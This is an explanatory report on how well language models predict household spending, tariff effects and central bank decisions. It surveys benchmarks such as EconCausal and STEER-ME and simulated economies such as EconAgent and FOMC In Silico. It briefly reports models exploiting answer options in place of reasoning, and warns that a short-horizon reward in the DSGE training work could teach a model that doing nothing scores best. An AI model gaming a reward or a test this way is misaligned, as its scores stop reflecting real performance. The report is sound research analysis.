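A model that accurately predicts people's beliefs may still not predict what they will do. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, note that expectations affect spending much less than standard economic theory assumes. In July 2026 they ran an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally advised them to cut back, and the conversation changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending. If enough people take such advice, earlier data will become less useful for predicting how households respond.

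### When simulated people are too alike

Lin and colleagues found that simulated respondents gave less varied forecasts and reasons than people did. Zarifhonarvar found that respondents simulated with proprietary models disagreed less than those simulated with open models. In DeBacker and Ghenis's laboratory test, simulated workers used nearly all their available hours under a flat tax, while people used 85% to 93% and behaved less predictably.

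The variety matters because a policy's total effect depends on all households, including those that are far from typical. Suppose 80 out of 100 households would spend 5% of a payment and the other 20 would spend 80%. If all 100 received the same amount, they would spend 20% of the money overall. A simulation in which every household behaved like the typical one would give a figure of 5%. It would also fail to show that paying only the 20 big spenders would raise spending four times as much per dollar as paying everyone.

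A model can even get a better relative MAE by making this mistake. In this example, predicting the median of 5% for everyone gives an average error of 15 percentage points, while predicting the true average of 20%, which is what a finance ministry needs, gives 24. The 5% answer to HouseholdBench's question about a permanent pay rise is also a median, so the average answer may be closer to the models' 30% to 40% than the 5% suggests. Huang and colleagues still find that the models overestimate on average.

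A similar problem arises when a model has to choose one outcome for each person. If every unemployed worker has a 55% chance of still being unemployed next month, "unemployed" is the best guess for each of them, but together those guesses imply that nobody finds a job. GPT-6 Astra predicted the most common outcome for every person in five of the nine tasks of this kind. Asking for probabilities instead might help, though the models' poor results on people's stated probabilities are not encouraging.

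Researchers can make a model's answers more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how random they are. Anesti and colleagues did this to match the spread of answers in the Bank of England survey. But random variation doesn't show which people will respond differently, and a government needs to know that when deciding who should receive a payment.

### How much survey data is a model worth?

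A ministry that doesn't trust a model's answers could survey households instead. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) compares the two options using a model's equivalent sample size, which is the amount of data on a particular task that a conventional machine-learning method would need to predict as accurately as the model.

Researchers estimate how much survey data a language model's existing knowledge can replace by measuring the model's error on a task, then training a conventional method on larger and larger samples until its error is equally low. If that takes 500 households, the model's knowledge is as useful for that task as a survey of 500 households. A ministry with records on 50,000 similar households would then do better to use them, while one with records on 100 might prefer the model.

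Gao, Han and Liang applied this to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968 and is also one of HouseholdBench's sources. They found that the model's knowledge was worth a lot of data for some economic variables and much less for others, so a good result for one variable doesn't justify skipping the survey for another. Making the same comparison for a policy's effect would also require data from households with and without the policy, which a government usually doesn't have before it adopts the policy.

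## Why are economy-wide effects harder to predict?

A tax rebate affects more than the households that receive it. Shops sell more and hire more staff, the new staff spend their wages, some prices rise, and the central bank may respond by raising interest rates. In partial equilibrium analysis, economists study one group or market while holding prices, wages and policy elsewhere fixed. Working out a policy's effect on a whole country requires general equilibrium analysis, which lets all of these adjust. This is much harder, even when the policy's first effect is easy to calculate.

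### A tariff works its way through an economy

In an example with illustrative numbers, a country puts a new 10% tariff on imports that make up 11% of household spending. If importers and shops pass on the whole tax, these goods cost 10% more and consumer prices rise by 1.1% overall. Because this rise happens only once, inflation is higher for about a year and then returns to its old rate, though prices stay higher.

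Pass-through is the share of a tariff that ends up in prices. If foreign suppliers and domestic shops absorb a fifth of the tariff by accepting lower margins, pass-through is 80% and consumer prices rise by about 0.9%.

The exchange rate may also change. A country that buys fewer imports needs less foreign currency, so its own currency tends to strengthen. If it strengthens by 3%, a product that used to arrive at $100 now costs about $97 before the 10% tariff and $106.70 after it. The price including the tariff rises by 6.7% instead of 10%, and with full pass-through consumer prices rise by about 0.7%. However, the stronger currency also makes the country's exports more expensive for foreigners.

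Only the size of the price rise is uncertain, but output and jobs could rise or fall. Some households will buy domestic goods instead of the more expensive imports, so domestic factories will produce more and hire more people if there are unemployed workers to hire. If nearly everyone already has a job, the factories have to hire workers away from other firms, and wages and prices rise more than output does.

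Many factories also use imported parts. Suppose a firm sells a machine for $100 and spends $60 on imported parts, leaving $40 for wages and profit. With full pass-through, the 10% tariff adds $6 to its costs. If foreign rivals pay the tariff too, the firm can charge up to $110 at home, leaving up to $44. Abroad it still gets $100, which leaves $34. The tariff can therefore make its domestic sales more profitable while making its exports less so.

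Other governments may retaliate by taxing the country's exports, which reduces employment in industries the original tariff didn't protect, such as farming. The tariff also raises revenue, worth up to 1.1% of household spending and less if imports fall. If the government gives this money back to households, the money offsets most of the price increase. If the government pays off debt instead, households are poorer and spend less.

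Finally, the central bank has to decide how to respond. It may ignore a one-off rise in prices. If it raises interest rates because it fears that higher prices will feed into wages, output and employment fall. If it worries more about weak demand, it may cut rates, which supports jobs.

The table adds up some of these effects on output, assuming that the government returns the revenue and households can buy about as much as before.

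| Step | Effect on output | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Households switch to domestic goods | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| Manufacturers pay more for parts | −0.3% | +0.3% |
| Other countries retaliate | −0.4% | −0.1% |
| Central bank cuts interest rates | +0.2% | +0.1% |

The total effect on output is a small difference between larger effects that pull in opposite directions, so a forecaster can understand every step and still get the sign wrong. In this example, retaliation turns a gain into a 0.1% loss, and the central bank's rate cut then raises the total to a 0.1% gain. If the bank raised rates instead and reduced output by 0.2%, the total would be a 0.3% loss. Even with the rate cut, a forecaster who thought that switching to domestic goods would add 0.4% instead of 0.6% would predict a 0.1% loss.

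The same reasoning may help explain Barnichon and Singh's finding that inflation fell after tariff increases. A tariff raises the price of imports, but if it also weakens demand enough, inflation can fall.

### What a comparison group can't show

Card and Krueger compared places that a policy affected directly with places that it didn't. The same method can give the wrong answer about a policy's effect on the whole country.

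Suppose a country taxes imported steel, and half of its regions make steel. Protection raises employment in those regions by 1%, but retaliation, higher interest rates and more expensive steel reduce employment by 0.8% in every region. Employment rises by 0.2% in the steel regions, falls by 0.8% in the others, and falls by 0.3% nationally. A researcher who compares the two kinds of region will correctly find that the steel regions did better by 1 percentage point, but that comparison won't show that the tariff reduced national employment.

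In symbols, the change in employment in region i is:

Change = βxᵢ + γX

Here xᵢ is the region's exposure to the policy (1 if it makes steel and 0 if it doesn't), and X is the average exposure across the country, 0.5. The difference between the effects on two regions is β(x₁ − x₂), because γX is the same for both. But the national effect is (β + γ)X. In the example, β is 1 and γ is −1.6, so the national effect is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3%.

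Economists call this problem the "missing intercept". A line fitted through the regions' results has the right slope, β, but its intercept combines the effects common to all regions with everything else that happened that year. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Truth on the Market, 2025) explains that the true effect on the exposed group is the measured gap plus the policy's effect on the comparison group. For the steel regions, that is 1% − 0.8% = 0.2%.

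Even a randomised trial can give a misleading picture of a programme's economy-wide effects. If a job-search course raises employment among participants by two percentage points compared with a control group, some participants may have taken jobs that people in the control group would otherwise have got. In the extreme case, participants gain one point, the control group loses one, and the course creates no jobs. A model could therefore predict all 1,459 effects in Vivalt's test perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of adopting the same programmes nationally.

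Economists can estimate the national effects that local results miss, but they need more information, because economic models with very different national effects of government spending can fit the same local evidence. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, propose a statistical method that estimates local and national effects together, and apply it to government spending and to the wealth people gain from rising share prices.

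Sometimes the part of a policy's effect that comparisons between households miss is small. Wolf's *The Missing Intercept* gives conditions under which extra private spending affects the economy exactly as extra government spending does. If those conditions hold and an extra dollar of government spending raises output by about a dollar, as some national data suggest, the knock-on effects roughly cancel out. Comparisons between households that received the 2008 US tax rebates at different times would then give about the right answer for the whole country. But Wolf needed national data to reach this conclusion, and the result doesn't carry over directly to tariffs, which also change firms' costs and the relative prices of goods.

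### From cause and effect to supply and demand

Predicting an economy-wide effect requires reasoning through many connected steps. An early test of single steps, *EconNLI* (Guo and Yang, 2024), asked models whether one event would cause another, using pairs of events from Wikipedia articles about economics and finance. GPT-4 scored about 0.84 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. ChatGPT scored about 0.76, and small open-weight models did little better than guessing. Asked what would happen if the amount of hard currency per person fell, ChatGPT answered that the currency would lose value and cause inflation. In theory, the opposite happens, because scarcer money buys more.

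These results date from January 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. But one of the test's answers shows a limitation that newer models don't remove. EconNLI counts it as correct that a minimum wage above the market level causes unemployment. The simplest textbook theory predicts this, but Card and Krueger found no loss of jobs when New Jersey raised its minimum wage. A model that always gives the textbook answer would do well on EconNLI but wrongly predict job losses in New Jersey.

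*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on microeconomic calculations. It divided microeconomics into 58 skills, such as finding the price at which supply equals demand, and included multiple-choice questions for more than half of them. Of the 27 models tested, OpenAI's o1-preview did best on all 13 skills it was given. Every other model struggled with some skills.

Some of the errors matter for policy:

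- **Adding up.** When models had to reason before seeing the answer options, they often forgot to multiply one consumer's demand by the number of consumers. Even with the options in view, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 38% right when the correct answer had five digits and 72% when it had six, perhaps because the large number served as a hint.
- **Budgets.** One task was to find the cheapest way for a consumer to reach a given level of satisfaction. In about half of its wrong answers, GPT-4o solved a more familiar problem instead, getting the most satisfaction from a fixed budget.
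- **Losses from monopoly.** Models had to calculate deadweight loss, the value of the trades that a monopoly's high price prevents. This requires little more than the area of a triangle, but nearly 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers used the same wrong formula.

Models also used the multiple-choice options to avoid working out the answer. When Raman and colleagues hid the four options until GPT-4o had finished reasoning, its accuracy on profit maximisation fell from 33% to 27%, close to guessing. A finance ministry forecasting a policy's effects has no list of options that is certain to include the right answer.

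All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason before answering, and it did well even on some skills where every other model was close to guessing, so current models probably find many of these problems easy. The models did better on market-wide questions than on most others, largely because the questions gave them the supply and demand equations, which someone making a real forecast would have to estimate first.

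### Knowing the mechanism without knowing the size

A simple example shows why those equations matter. Suppose that at a price of P dollars, buyers want 120 − 2P units of a product and sellers offer 4P. The two are equal at a price of $20, with 80 units sold. The government then adds a tax of $6 per unit. Buyers now pay $24, sellers keep $18, and sales fall to 72 units. The price buyers pay has risen by $4 of the $6 tax, so pass-through is 67%.

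Now suppose that buyers want 160 − 4P units instead. Before the tax, the price is still $20 and sales are still 80 units, so nothing in that day's figures distinguishes the two markets. But with the tax, buyers pay $23 and pass-through is only 50%. For straight-line supply and demand in a competitive market, the general formula is:

Pass-through = s / (s + d)

Here s is how many more units sellers offer when the price rises by a dollar, and d is how many fewer units buyers purchase. A model can explain this formula well without having the values of s and d for imported washing machines. Economists must estimate these values from how sellers and buyers responded to past price changes, but people may respond differently to a large tariff that they expect to last.

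### Predicting what economists found

Newer benchmarks use published findings instead of textbook answers. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) collects 10,490 results from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. A model is given the setting, a cause and an outcome, and predicts whether the study found an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or mixed effects. The best models got about 84% right.

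In a harder version, the model is also given the result of a related study from another setting. For example, it might be told that higher subsidies increased insurance take-up in a Chinese province, then asked to predict their effect on an American insurance exchange. The 19 models averaged 75% accuracy, but repeating the first study's result would have scored 70%. In the 124 pairs where the two studies had different results, the models averaged 44%. They got 56% of the same questions right without the first study, so the finding from another setting made their predictions worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than average, at 81%.

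A ministry could cause the same error by giving a model research on old tariffs. Barnichon and Singh studied the years 1869–1941, and the United States had no central bank for more than half of that period. Their finding about inflation may not apply to a country where a central bank adjusts interest rates every few weeks.

The models were especially bad at predicting that a study would find no significant effect, getting only 19% of these cases right. Some of those studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, which is hard for any forecaster to anticipate. But a tendency to predict a rise or a fall is a problem when forecasting the effects of policies like tariffs, whose effects on output may largely cancel out.

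EconCausal's labels also leave out the size of effects. A model gets full credit for predicting that a tariff reduces employment whether the true loss is 5,000 jobs or 500,000.

Errors could also favor one political side. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, picked out 1,056 of the findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the evidence supported the interventionist side. The average gap was 8.5 percentage points for proprietary models and 14.2 for open-weight ones, but the gap was only 1 point in trade, compared with 20 in healthcare. Two Claude models were slightly more accurate when the evidence supported the free-market side.

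Part of this gap may come from the models favouring the more common answer, rather than from ideology. The evidence supported the interventionist side in 58% of the cases where it supported either side, and the models chose that side 60% of the time. A forecaster who favours the more common answer will be more accurate when that answer is right. However, the gap remained after the researchers matched questions by topic and estimated difficulty.

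### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Asking a model to reason step by step may help it follow long chains of cause and effect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, by the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026), tested this with four models on 40 published policy evaluations. In one of them, daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. On questions with three possible answers, step-by-step reasoning raised the models' average accuracy by 27 percentage points when the result was obvious, but by only 14 when it was counter-intuitive. Across all the ways of asking, GPT-5.2 got 96% right and the older GPT-4.1 got 68%.

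Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the question. The models averaged 81% with a plain question, but only 57% when the question falsely stated that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. This is worrying if ministers ask leading questions. All 40 studies are prominent, so the models had probably read about them, and the test therefore measures how well models use what they know. Forecasting the effects of a new policy would be harder.

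A clear chain of reasoning is also weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and found that even their wrong answers included explanations and reached conclusions that followed from the reasoning shown.

Czasonis, Song and Turkington (2026) are more optimistic. In *The Economic Logic of Large Language Models*, published by the investment firm State Street, they asked models to infer economic growth from other hypothetical economic conditions. They conclude that models can combine knowledge from different fields, which may give them an advantage over narrower statistical methods. That ability could help with conditional forecasts, though not necessarily with predicting the effects of policies.

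### No scored test of the whole chain

No published benchmark scores language models on the size of a policy's economy-wide effects or checks whether their forecasts account for price adjustment, household budgets and the central bank's response together. The basic obstacle is that nobody can observe the same economy without the policy.

Simulated societies of language models don't yet fill this gap. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) points out that prices in these simulations seldom come from balancing supply and demand, and that researchers rarely check the results against national statistics. The accounts often don't have to add up either, so a simulated household might spend money it never received. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a stricter simulation, in which 100 AI agents run a town for 26 simulated weeks and a ledger records every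 payment. It is designed to test whether prices, wages and wealth react to shocks as they do in a real economy.

The closest thing to a scored test uses simulated economies, where researchers can calculate the true outcome. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) trained neural networks on data from simulated economies and tested them on extreme shocks and new policy rules. The networks were accurate under familiar conditions, but their errors were up to about 40 times as large after extreme shocks.

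Xu then trained the same networks on simulated data that included rare disasters and alternative policies. This roughly halved the errors after extreme shocks and cut them by a factor of 10 to 280 when a new policy pushed the economy into unfamiliar conditions. A real country can't supply this kind of data, because it has only one history and has tried only a few policies.

Language models might work better than Xu's networks in unfamiliar conditions, because the networks learned only from numbers, while language models were also trained on text about other countries' crises and policies. But the correct answers in this test come from the simulator's equations, which may not describe a real economy accurately.

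## Can simulated economies or formal economic models fill the gap?

A language model can answer a question about a tariff directly without accounting for how shops, workers and the central bank would later react. Researchers have tried two ways of adding those reactions. One is to put many simulated respondents in an artificial economy, where each one's choices affect the others. The other is to have a language model operate a formal economic model, whose equations calculate the reactions.

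### One month in EconAgent

Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *EconAgent*, built one of the first artificial economies of this kind. It has a government, a bank and 100 households, and GPT-3.5 Turbo makes the decisions for every household. Ages and wages follow US data for 2018. A simulated month goes like this:

1. The software describes each household's situation to the model. One household is Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York with $12,456 in savings. He will earn $84,145 if he works this month, which is less than last month. The description also covers his taxes, his recent spending, the price of essential goods and the interest rate.
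2. The model answers with two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the household's willingness to work, which becomes its probability of working that month. The other is the share of its savings and income that it wants to spend.
3. Everyone who works puts in 168 hours and produces 168 units of goods. The government taxes incomes at the 2018 federal rates and divides the revenue equally.
4. The software compares D, the amount households want to buy, with G, the stock of goods:

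φ = (D − G) / (the larger of D and G)

5. If goods are short, the price rises by a random percentage of up to 10% × φ, and each wage by up to 5% × φ. If there is a surplus, prices and wages fall in the same way.
6. Households shop in random order until the goods run out.

For example, if households want 12,000 units and the stock is 10,000, φ is about 0.17, so the price rises by at most 1.7% and wages by at most 0.8%.

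At the end of each quarter, the model also writes a short reflection on recent conditions, which it can use in later decisions. Once a year, the bank sets the interest rate with a version of the Taylor rule, a standard formula for central bank behaviour:

Interest rate = 3% + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + 0.5 × (4% − unemployment)

With inflation at 4% and unemployment at 6%, the two adjustments cancel out and the rate is 3%. The formula never sets a rate below zero.

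After the third simulated year, inflation stayed between −5% and 5%, and unemployment was mostly between 2% and 12%. When Li and colleagues replaced the language model with older hand-written rules for household behaviour, inflation sometimes swung by more than 20%. The version with the language model also reproduced two patterns found in real economies. Wages rose more slowly when unemployment was high (the Phillips curve, with a correlation of −0.62), and output grew more slowly when unemployment was rising (Okun's law, with a correlation of −0.92).

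### How much comes from the market rules?

The simulation's design nearly guarantees the stronger of those two correlations. Each worker produces a fixed 168 units a month, and real GDP is total production valued at a constant price. If 2% fewer people work, output must fall by 2%, regardless of the language model.

The Phillips curve is better evidence that the language model contributes something. When fewer people work, fewer goods are produced, which by itself would cause shortages and push wages up. With hand-written household rules, wages rose faster when unemployment was high. GPT-3.5 Turbo's households spent less when unemployment was high, which reduced demand, so wages rose more slowly.

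But in EconAgent, the unemployment rate is the share of people who turn down work, which isn't what a finance minister means by unemployment. The simulation has no firms, so nobody gets laid off, and everyone who is out of work receives a job offer each month. It therefore can't capture the job losses when a tariff makes parts too expensive and a car factory closes.

Li and colleagues also simulated a real shock by adding a sentence to the prompts from March 2020 onwards, saying that the government had declared a national emergency because of Covid-19. Simulated unemployment jumped, as it did in reality, though the figures didn't match. This is weak evidence of forecasting ability, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data include accounts of the pandemic's effect on jobs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation has reproduced only broad patterns, and that its households need to respond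 more realistically to small changes in policy.

Errors in simulating individual households can also add up. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people show less aversion to losses than real people do and give less weight to the future. If all the households in a simulation give the future too little weight, they will all save too little, and adding more households won't average out the error.

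### A tax planner and a hundred workers

Tax rates are fixed in EconAgent, but in *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) a language model sets them. The simulated economy has up to 100 workers, whose skills match the distribution of US incomes. Each worker has a short biography. One, for example, is a 32-year-old who runs a technology start-up and sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers choose how many hours to work, and their income is their skill multiplied by their hours. At the start of each tax year, the language model, acting as planner, can raise or lower the rate in each tax bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The government shares the revenue equally, and workers then have 128 rounds to adjust their hours before the planner can change the rates again.

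The planner tries to maximise social welfare, a weighted sum of the workers' utility in which low-income workers count for more. Utility is a score that rises with after-tax income and falls with hours worked. In one version, the model also labels each worker as satisfied or dissatisfied with the tax system, and dissatisfied workers lose a large part of their score.

Karten and colleagues compare the planner with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best marginal tax rate at a given income:

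Rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, a is higher when fewer of them are very rich, and e is the elasticity of taxable income. Suppose G is 0.2 and a is 2. With the elasticity of 0.364 that DeBacker and Ghenis got from GPT-4o, the best rate is 52%. With the 1.280 they got from GPT-4o-mini, it is less than half that, at 24%.

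With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's rates raised social welfare by 93% compared with actual US rates. The rates that Karten and colleagues label as Saez's raised it by 114%, although the paper's abstract says that the planner improves on Saez. With seven brackets, they couldn't estimate a single elasticity for Saez's formula, so they searched for better rates near the planner's solution, which gave the Saez rates an advantage. In a simpler test with three brackets, where they could apply the formula, the formula's rates also beat the planner's.

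Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, so coming this close by trial and error is impressive. But a high score shows only that the planner is good at finding taxes that suit these simulated workers. The workers also learn by trial and error, to maximise a formula that Karten and colleagues wrote. If a worker's utility falls after a cut in hours, the next prompt includes an instruction to increase them. The workers' response to a tax therefore depends heavily on that formula, and real people may respond differently. Some of the 93% gain may also come from workers no longer losing points for dissatisfaction.

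Karten and colleagues list other limits: workers' skills never change, their hours adjust within a single tax year, one small model simulates everyone, and there is no trade.

### A simulated Federal Reserve

Simulating policymakers could supply one of the missing reactions, the central bank's. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve officials who set US interest rates. In a rerun of the July 2025 meeting, the simulated committee chose a rate of 4.42%, within the 4.25–4.50% range that the real committee kept.

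A longer version by Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) covers 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. GPT-4o plays each member, using a biography and the economic data available at the time. The members discuss the economy and then say which interest rate they favour. The chair proposes a rate and the committee votes. If a majority dissents, the software adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

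The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Forecaster | All 218 meetings | 74 meetings when the rate changed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 0.083 | 0.128 |
| Same members' opinions, combined by a formula | 0.075 | 0.136 |
| No change | 0.126 | 0.370 |
| Taylor rule | 0.396 | 0.350 |

The simulated committee clearly beat the no-change baseline when rates moved. Discussion mainly made members agree more and did little to improve accuracy, since a formula that combined their initial opinions did about as well. The futures market, where traders bet on the real committee's next decision, would be a tougher comparison.

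These are backtests, and GPT-4o could recall 97% of the decisions when asked directly. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation didn't rely on this memory. The average error was 0.082 points before the model's knowledge cutoff and 0.091 after it, and nine of the ten largest errors were at meetings whose outcome the model could recall. That is reassuring, but only 22 meetings came after the cutoff. The simulated committee also got the direction of policy right at only 78% of meetings in the most recent period, against 91% overall. A similar system, *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), got 93.75% of decisions right for 2023–2024, but with eight scheduled meetings a year, that is 15 out of 16.

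Kazinnik and Sinclair then used the committee for experiments. In one, the US president demanded an interest rate one percentage point lower. When only the chair knew about the demand, it had almost no effect on the final rate, because the other members voted the chair's proposal down. When the demand was public, the members' own preferences shifted and the rate fell by about 0.1 points. In another experiment, with high inflation and rising unemployment, the rate at the end of the year was 1.68 points higher when four members were replaced with historical supporters of higher rates than when they were replaced with supporters of lower ones.

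The first result depends heavily on the voting rules. The median member's rate automatically replaces a failed proposal, so a chair without allies can't win. There is also little historical evidence to check the result against. Kazinnik and Sinclair say that the only well-documented case of a president directly pressuring a Fed chair is Richard Nixon and Arthur Burns before the 1972 election. They think the pressure worked by changing beliefs, as in their simulation, but one disputed episode can't confirm the size of the effect.

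The second experiment also leaves out the rest of the economy. All the committees face the same path of inflation and unemployment, even though one raises interest rates and another cuts them sharply. The simulation can suggest how a central bank would react to a tariff, but a separate model has to calculate how that reaction affects jobs and prices.

### Simulated trade wars

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six invented countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets. Talks open once a year for five years. If an importer promises one supplier 30% of its market, the software divides the other 70% among the remaining suppliers in proportion to their existing shares. Exporters sometimes can't produce everything they have promised, so a deal may deliver less than agreed.

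This simulation tested whether reaching agreements benefits the countries' economies. Agents using GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 out of 100 for their countries' economic health. Agents that also learned from the results of earlier deals agreed 85% of the time and scored 68.8.

A government can't use the results to predict what a trade war would do, though. Each country's growth comes from one equation, in which a better trade balance raises growth and a heavier import burden lowers it. Kong and colleagues chose the size of these effects instead of estimating them from data, so how much a tariff changes growth is an assumption built into the simulation. They describe the benchmark as non-predictive.

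Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, compared a simulation with a real trade shock, the American tariffs of April 2025. Their simulated investors traded shares in two invented companies, an established chemical firm and a young technology firm, over five days. The researchers gave them more information in stages and measured the ratio of buy orders to sell orders:

| Information | Chemical firm | Technology firm |
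|---|---|---|
| None about tariffs | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| A headline before the announcement | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Plus a summary of research on earlier tariffs | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Plus daily news | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Shares in three real chemical companies fell by 16–21% between 1 and 7 April, while shares in three technology companies fell by 7–16%. Kuroki and colleagues conclude that their last simulation got the direction right, because the simulated investors wanted to sell shares in both firms, and more so in the chemical firm.

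The language model predated the tariffs, but the daily news revealed much of the outcome. One article reported that the Dow Jones share index had fallen by 1,600 points, and another reported a fall of 2,200. The research summary also mentioned an 11.5% fall in share prices after earlier tariff announcements. Without the daily news, the simulated investors were wrongly keener to sell shares in the technology firm. Even a perfect forecast of share prices over a week would be little help in predicting jobs or consumer prices a year later.

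### Different rules, same pattern

*Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) notes that some simulated economies, built from survey data on real households and firms, have shown the potential to forecast as well as DSGE models. But those simulations use written rules for behaviour, so their results don't show how well simulations that use language models would forecast.

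Researchers usually judge a simulated economy by whether it reproduces patterns seen in real ones. The trouble is that many different rules can produce the same pattern. Suppose that whenever incomes fall by $1 billion, spending falls by $500 million. Here are two invented economies that both fit:

- In economy A, half of all income goes to households with no savings, which have to cut their spending by the full amount they lose. The other households don't cut theirs.
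- In economy B, every household has savings but expects the fall in income to last, so it cuts its spending by half of what it loses.

Now the government sends everyone an equal share of a one-off $1 billion payment. In economy A, the households without savings spend their money, and if they are half the population, spending rises by $500 million. In economy B, households know the payment won't be repeated and save nearly all of it. The two economies look identical in the original data, but a government trying to raise spending would have good reason to send the payment only in economy A.

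*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 simulations that use language models, most of them of social life rather than the economy. For validation, fourteen relied mainly on loose comparison with well-known social patterns, and many others relied on people's judgement of whether the behaviour looked believable. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make agent-based simulations even harder to validate. Researchers can read a written rule and question it, but they can't easily find out why a language model produced a decision to save. A model may also reproduce a historical episode because its training data described it, rather than through the simulated interactions.

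Better tests are possible. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls validation methods for these simulations "nascent", but describes one protocol that checks whether a simulation replicates established experiments before having it make new predictions. For economic policy, researchers could check whether a simulation reproduces the effect of a well-studied rebate, then change the market rules within a plausible range and see whether the result holds. If a small change in how quickly prices adjust reverses the effect of a tariff, that assumption determines the result, rather than the language model's behaviour.

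### Putting a model in charge of a DSGE simulator

Dubey and colleagues connected a language model to six DSGE simulators, which range from a simple model of business cycles to one designed for pandemics. Some let the language model change interest rates or government spending, while others give it only one control. Each episode has four turns. After each turn, the simulator advances one period, and the language model can't undo its earlier choices.

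The reward depends on how far the economy is from its targets:

Loss = sum of weight × (outcome − target)²

If inflation is 4% with a target of 2%, output is 1% below its target, and both have a weight of 1, the loss for that period is 4 + 1 = 5. In the planning version, the simulator adds up the losses over an eight-period forecast. The model earns a reward when the loss falls from one turn to the next, minus penalties for large policy changes and invalid answers.

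The policy may not have caused a fall in the loss, because the economy might have recovered anyway. Dubey and colleagues therefore plan to copy the simulated economy and run it again from the same point without any policy action.

Dubey and colleagues are training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, with two methods, GRPO and PPO. GRPO compares the total rewards of four complete attempts from the same starting point. PPO trains a second network to estimate how promising the situation is at each step. They expect PPO to work better because a rate cut may take several quarters to help, and PPO can use the second network's estimates to credit the early decision.

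The training results are still to come, but Dubey and colleagues report a potential problem with the reward. When they tried some actions by hand in a simulated recession, using a short forecast, a small interest rate cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. Textbooks recommend cutting rates in a recession, but the harms showed up in the score before the benefits did. A model trained on this reward might learn that doing nothing is safest because the forecast is short, even when a rate cut would be better policy.

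*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a language model that tested tax policies in a simulated economy before choosing one. Simulated GDP for 2025 was 8.9% higher than when the language model chose taxes directly, and 10.3% higher when the simulation included an epidemic. These effects are very large for one year's tax policy, so either the direct choices were very poor or the simulated economy is unusually sensitive to taxes. The language model was also scored on the same simulated economy it had used to test policies, so the gain doesn't show that its taxes would work in a real one.

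### Books that balance, equations that may be wrong

The main advantage of using an economic model is that the accounts have to add up. In Mi and colleagues' economy, the government has to satisfy this equation every year:

Old debt with interest + spending = new debt + taxes

A $50 billion tax cut with no reduction in spending raises government debt by $50 billion if nothing else changes. A language model that proposes such a cut in prose can leave out the added debt.

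The assumptions in a formal economic model are also easier to trace. An official who thinks households respond less to taxes than the model assumes can change that number and rerun the model. With EconAgent, the official would have to rewrite the prompt and hope that the simulated households changed in the intended way.

The same arrangement would suit the CGE models that economists use for trade, or tax-benefit models, which apply tax and benefit rules to a survey of households to estimate who gains and who loses. The language model would turn a minister's proposal into settings for the economic model and explain the results. This is hard because proposals leave a lot out. "A 10% tariff on steel" doesn't specify which products count as steel, whether other countries retaliate or what happens to the revenue. If the language model fills these gaps badly, the economic model will calculate the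 effects of the wrong policy, but the settings are on record, so an economist can check them.

But a language model can't correct mistakes in equations it isn't allowed to change. If an economic model has no imported parts, it will miss the damage a tariff does to manufacturers, however well the language model chooses the settings. Testing against past data may not reveal such mistakes either. Mi and colleagues' forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual levels of output, consumption and capital, but even a forecast of no change in output would typically have missed by only about 2% or 3%, because rich economies usually grow by only that much a year. Sudden turns such as the 2020 pandemic were harder to predict. The simulated households also learned their behaviour from people living under past policies, so the Lucas critique still applies.

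One partial remedy is to run the same policy through several economic models. Dubey and colleagues plan to report each simulator's results separately, and the worst case, instead of averaging them into a single score. If a tariff raises output in three simulators and lowers it in the other three, the average could be close to zero, so a minister should see the separate results first.

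## How do models handle the 2025 tariffs and other shocks with little precedent?

In his 1976 "Lucas critique", the economist Robert Lucas objected to predicting the effects of new policies by assuming that people would respond as they had to past ones. He argued that people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that shops raise the price of an imported product only if they expect the tariff on it to last, because customers dislike prices that keep going up and down. After three months:

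Average price rise = tariff × share of shops that expect it to last

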